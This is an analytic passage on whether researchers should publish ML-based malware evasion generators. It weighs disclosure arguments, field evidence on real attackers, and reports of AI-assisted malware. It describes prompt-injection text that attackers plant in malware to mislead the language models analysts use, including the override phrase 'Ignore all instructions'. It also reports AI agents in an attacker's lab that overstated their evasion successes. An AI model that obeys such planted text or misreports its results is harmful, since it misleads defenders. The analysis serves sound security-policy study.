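Researchers sometimes add that another team will soon publish the same thing, so their paper makes little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, since every team could use it. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They also count only the effects on security, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing for its other benefits to science.

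### Why lessons from software may not carry over

Publishing a software flaw after warning the vendor tends to help defenders, because almost every factor favors publication. Attackers will probably find the flaw anyway, the vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

Publication serves lock owners badly because locks are hard to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and a fix would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, though publishing flaws was normal in computer security.

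Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI research to resemble the locks, because AI can exploit how people deal with one another. Criminals had already used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. Recognising people by their voices is too useful to give up, and no vendor can patch it. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They called their analysis preliminary and expected the results to vary within the field.

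Their main objection doesn't apply to an evasion generator, because the generator attacks a program that a vendor can update. But they also had doubts about automatic detection. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, removed every article that their detector caught. The detector then did worse on the remaining articles, unless they trained it on many of them. Malware detectors are in much the same position. Their makers have only a partial technical remedy, and they have to keep applying it.

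| Factor | Flaw in a home router | Evasion generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would have it anyway | Likely, since others may find the flaw | Likely for a few skilled groups |
| Attackers can use it | Easily, with a ready-made exploit | Easily with a trained generator, with more work from a description |
| Defenders already know | Usually not | They know that models can fail, but not how their own will do |
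| A remedy exists | A patch removes the flaw | Retraining reduces the evasion rate |
| The remedy spreads | One patch serves every owner who installs it | Each vendor must produce and test its own |

CERT/CC's 2020 note on gradient descent already warned that attackers can fool learned models, so another general warning adds little. Vendors lack measurements of their own products and the samples to improve them. A working generator can provide both, but it is also the most useful thing to give a criminal, which makes it difficult to choose what to publish.

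### The case for publishing

A vendor can't train a detector on attacks it has never seen. A published generator supplies such attacks, so the vendor doesn't have to build its own generator or wait for criminals to use one. The training helps more if the generator's output is varied, as McFadden's comparison of APG and REPLICANT showed.

Buyers also gain from publication. A bank choosing an antivirus product cannot inspect the model, and the vendor has little reason to advertise the product's failures. After Skylight's disclosure, Cylance's customers could add other layers of protection without waiting for a repair. But buyers learn something only if researchers test a product that people buy, so MalGPT's result against MalConv did not help them decide which product to avoid. Researchers can report a product's failure without releasing the program that caused it.

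Supporters can add that criminals already have easier ways to avoid detection, so a generator would help them little. Litvak's study of tool reuse fits this view, since attackers ignored free credential stealers when they had better ones. But if criminals have no use for the generator, a vendor that trains against it is preparing for an attack that hardly ever happens, so publication has less benefit as well as less harm.

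### The case against

Anyone can download a public generator, but only some vendors have what they need to turn it into protection: people who understand the model, a large stock of harmless files for checking false alarms, and time. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models. Antivirus vendors are probably better prepared, since Anderson treats full-scale security products as an exception to the general neglect. Even so, the figure is a reason not to assume that a published attack will lead to a defence.

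Even a capable vendor gets only partial protection, because attackers can extend a public generator and authors cannot take back a release if they change their minds. GitHub removed ARTEX, an AI framework for hacking, but The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers later counted 8,427 of its control consoles exposed on the internet. About 90% of them had first appeared after the removal. The count shows how little a takedown achieves once copies are circulating, although ARTEX is not an evasion generator and the count covers consoles rather than attacks.

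AI may also be moving more criminals into the Goldilocks zone. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's finding that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks.

### What was known by 2023

The extent of this harm depends on whether criminals want evasion generators. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this. One of them was Fabio Pierazzi, who had helped to create APG. The gradients in the title measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's score, and many laboratory attacks depend on them.

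Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI, and found no incident caused by inputs designed to fool a model. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a learned detector to find phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

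A 2021 contest challenged entrants to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own knowledge of the field. Academic research rarely takes account of such skill. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 covered attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. The literature therefore could not show whether a generator would save a criminal money or effort.

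Only half of the papers came with public code. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to release their code so that others can find and correct any mistakes, which is another argument for publishing generators.

The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is more confident than the paper's evidence. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their case study is also about phishing pages, not malware. The claim about gradients does not cover every malware generator, since MalGPT had no access to MalConv's gradients.

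*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* still influences the debate, but researchers have repeated its claim more often than they have tested it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a MITRE collection. One problem it lists is that academics carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns programs that detect intruders in network traffic, cites Apruzzese et al. for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks.

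Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were "very few cases" in which real adversaries had used gradient-based attacks to do specific harm to a working system. They gave the usual explanation, that such attacks are rarely the easiest way to reach the attacker's goal. But they thought Gmail was an exception, because misleading the model that sorted files was much easier than fooling the specialist scanners behind it. Criminals could therefore start using gradient-based attacks more often as companies put learned models into more of their systems.

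### What threat researchers saw in 2025 and 2026

Newer reports describe real attackers using AI to avoid detection, but some of the malware in circulation was built in laboratories. Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, ransomware controlled by a language model, as a demonstration. The security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

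Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) measures how much of this malware reaches real victims. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on its customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait. The company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. Unit 42 concluded that AI had changed how people wrote malware but had not helped it evade detection.

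That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old when the report came out. The search also covered only samples that somebody had already identified, so malware that had evaded everyone would not have been among the 405.

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code as a disguise. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) lists four malware families that use AI for concealment and describes such work as "often experimental". Attackers with suspected links to Russia had used two of the four, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained filler code that a language model had written to hide what the programs did. Google gives no figure for how often this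 defeated a detector.

Some attackers now target the AI systems used for defence. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples that Cisco's Talos research team collected between January 2025 and July 2026. They contained text meant to mislead the language models that help analysts examine malware. The most effective text worked in about 35% of test runs. One text appeared word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four attackers. These attackers needed no machine learning of their own, and they targeted a model that reads text, unlike the detectors MalGPT was meant to evade. Still, the copying shows how readily attackers adopt a trick that is free to use.

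Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the case closest to an evasion generator. An attacker, whom Sophos links to ransomware and data theft, built a private lab to test malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. AI agents helped write the malware and run the tests, while people directed and reviewed the work. The attacker told the agents to read published security research and try to reproduce its techniques. The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success later, but Sophos found that the lab's records did not necessarily support the later claim.

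None of these cases involves a generator trained to get malware past a learned detector, but the Sophos case weakens the assumption that criminals ignore research because it is hard to read and apply. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly use frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Such attackers may need a published generator less, but they would also find one easier to set up and run.

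### Why successful evasion is hard to observe

A detector raises no alert when it misses malware. The vendor may learn of the miss later, from another product or from the damage. Even then, the vendor may not be able to tell from the file whether somebody altered it by hand, used a generator or wrote something new. Joyce's collection of malware that every product on VirusTotal at first missed does not show how its makers evaded detection.

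The phishing study had a similar gap. Its 9,000 samples were pages that the detector scored as uncertain. A page that completely evaded the detector would have received a confident score as harmless, so the researchers would never have seen it.

Investigators learn more when they can see an attacker's own computer. Sophos noticed the private laboratory because one of the laboratory's machines appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed attackers' requests to AI coding tools, using records Talos had collected from the attackers' machines. Such evidence is direct but probably over-represents careless attackers.

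A short calculation shows how much the lack of known cases proves. Let s be the share of evasive malware that comes from generators, d the chance that an analyst recognises such a file, and n the number of evasive files that analysts examine. If the files are independent,

chance of finding no cases = (1 − s × d)ⁿ

Suppose that generators produce 2% of evasive malware and analysts recognise 5% of the generated files. Among 1,000 evasive files, about 20 would come from generators, but analysts would have a 37% chance of identifying none of them. If they could recognise half, that chance would be less than one in 10,000. The absence of known cases is therefore good evidence only if analysts know what a generator's output looks like. Publishing a generator could help with that, since vendors could study the files it produces.

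### A large provider and a small vendor

The same release can protect one company's customers and endanger another's. Imagine a large cloud provider that runs its detector on its own servers and has a machine-learning team, and a small vendor that has two engineers and installs its detector on customers' computers. If n altered files arrive each day, and the vendor finishes retraining after t days,

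files that pass in a year = n × [p × t + q × (365 − t)]

where p is the share that pass before retraining and q is the share that pass afterwards. Suppose that p is 25% and q is 2%, that some criminals already have a similar generator, and that publication makes such attacks four times as common. Suppose also that neither company would discover the weakness without the publication.

| | Large provider | Small vendor |
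|---|---|---|
| Altered files a day, without publication | 100 | 10 |
| Altered files a day, with publication | 400 | 40 |
| Days needed to retrain | 10 | 300 |
| Files that pass in a year, without publication | 9,125 | 913 |
| Files that pass in a year, with publication | 3,840 | 3,052 |

Publication cuts the number of successful files by more than half for the large provider's customers and more than triples it for the small vendor's. With these invented figures, customers benefit only if their company retrains its detector within 67 days. The small vendor might do even worse in practice, because attackers who fail against the large provider could turn to easier targets.

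The result depends heavily on what each side would have known without publication. If no criminal had such a generator before publication, every file that evaded detection would be an additional harm. If the large provider had already found the weakness and retrained, 730 files would pass in a year without publication and 2,920 with it, so publication would harm its customers too. Shevlane and Dafoe consider such independent discovery most likely at large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers, so the companies best able to use a published generator may need it least.

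A small vendor could reduce its disadvantage by licensing a detector from a larger company, which would then do the retraining. It could also receive altered samples through an industry group. Unit 42 shared its findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who use such information to protect their customers. If researchers sent samples through a group like this before publication, a small member could start retraining sooner, but a vendor outside the group would get no early help.
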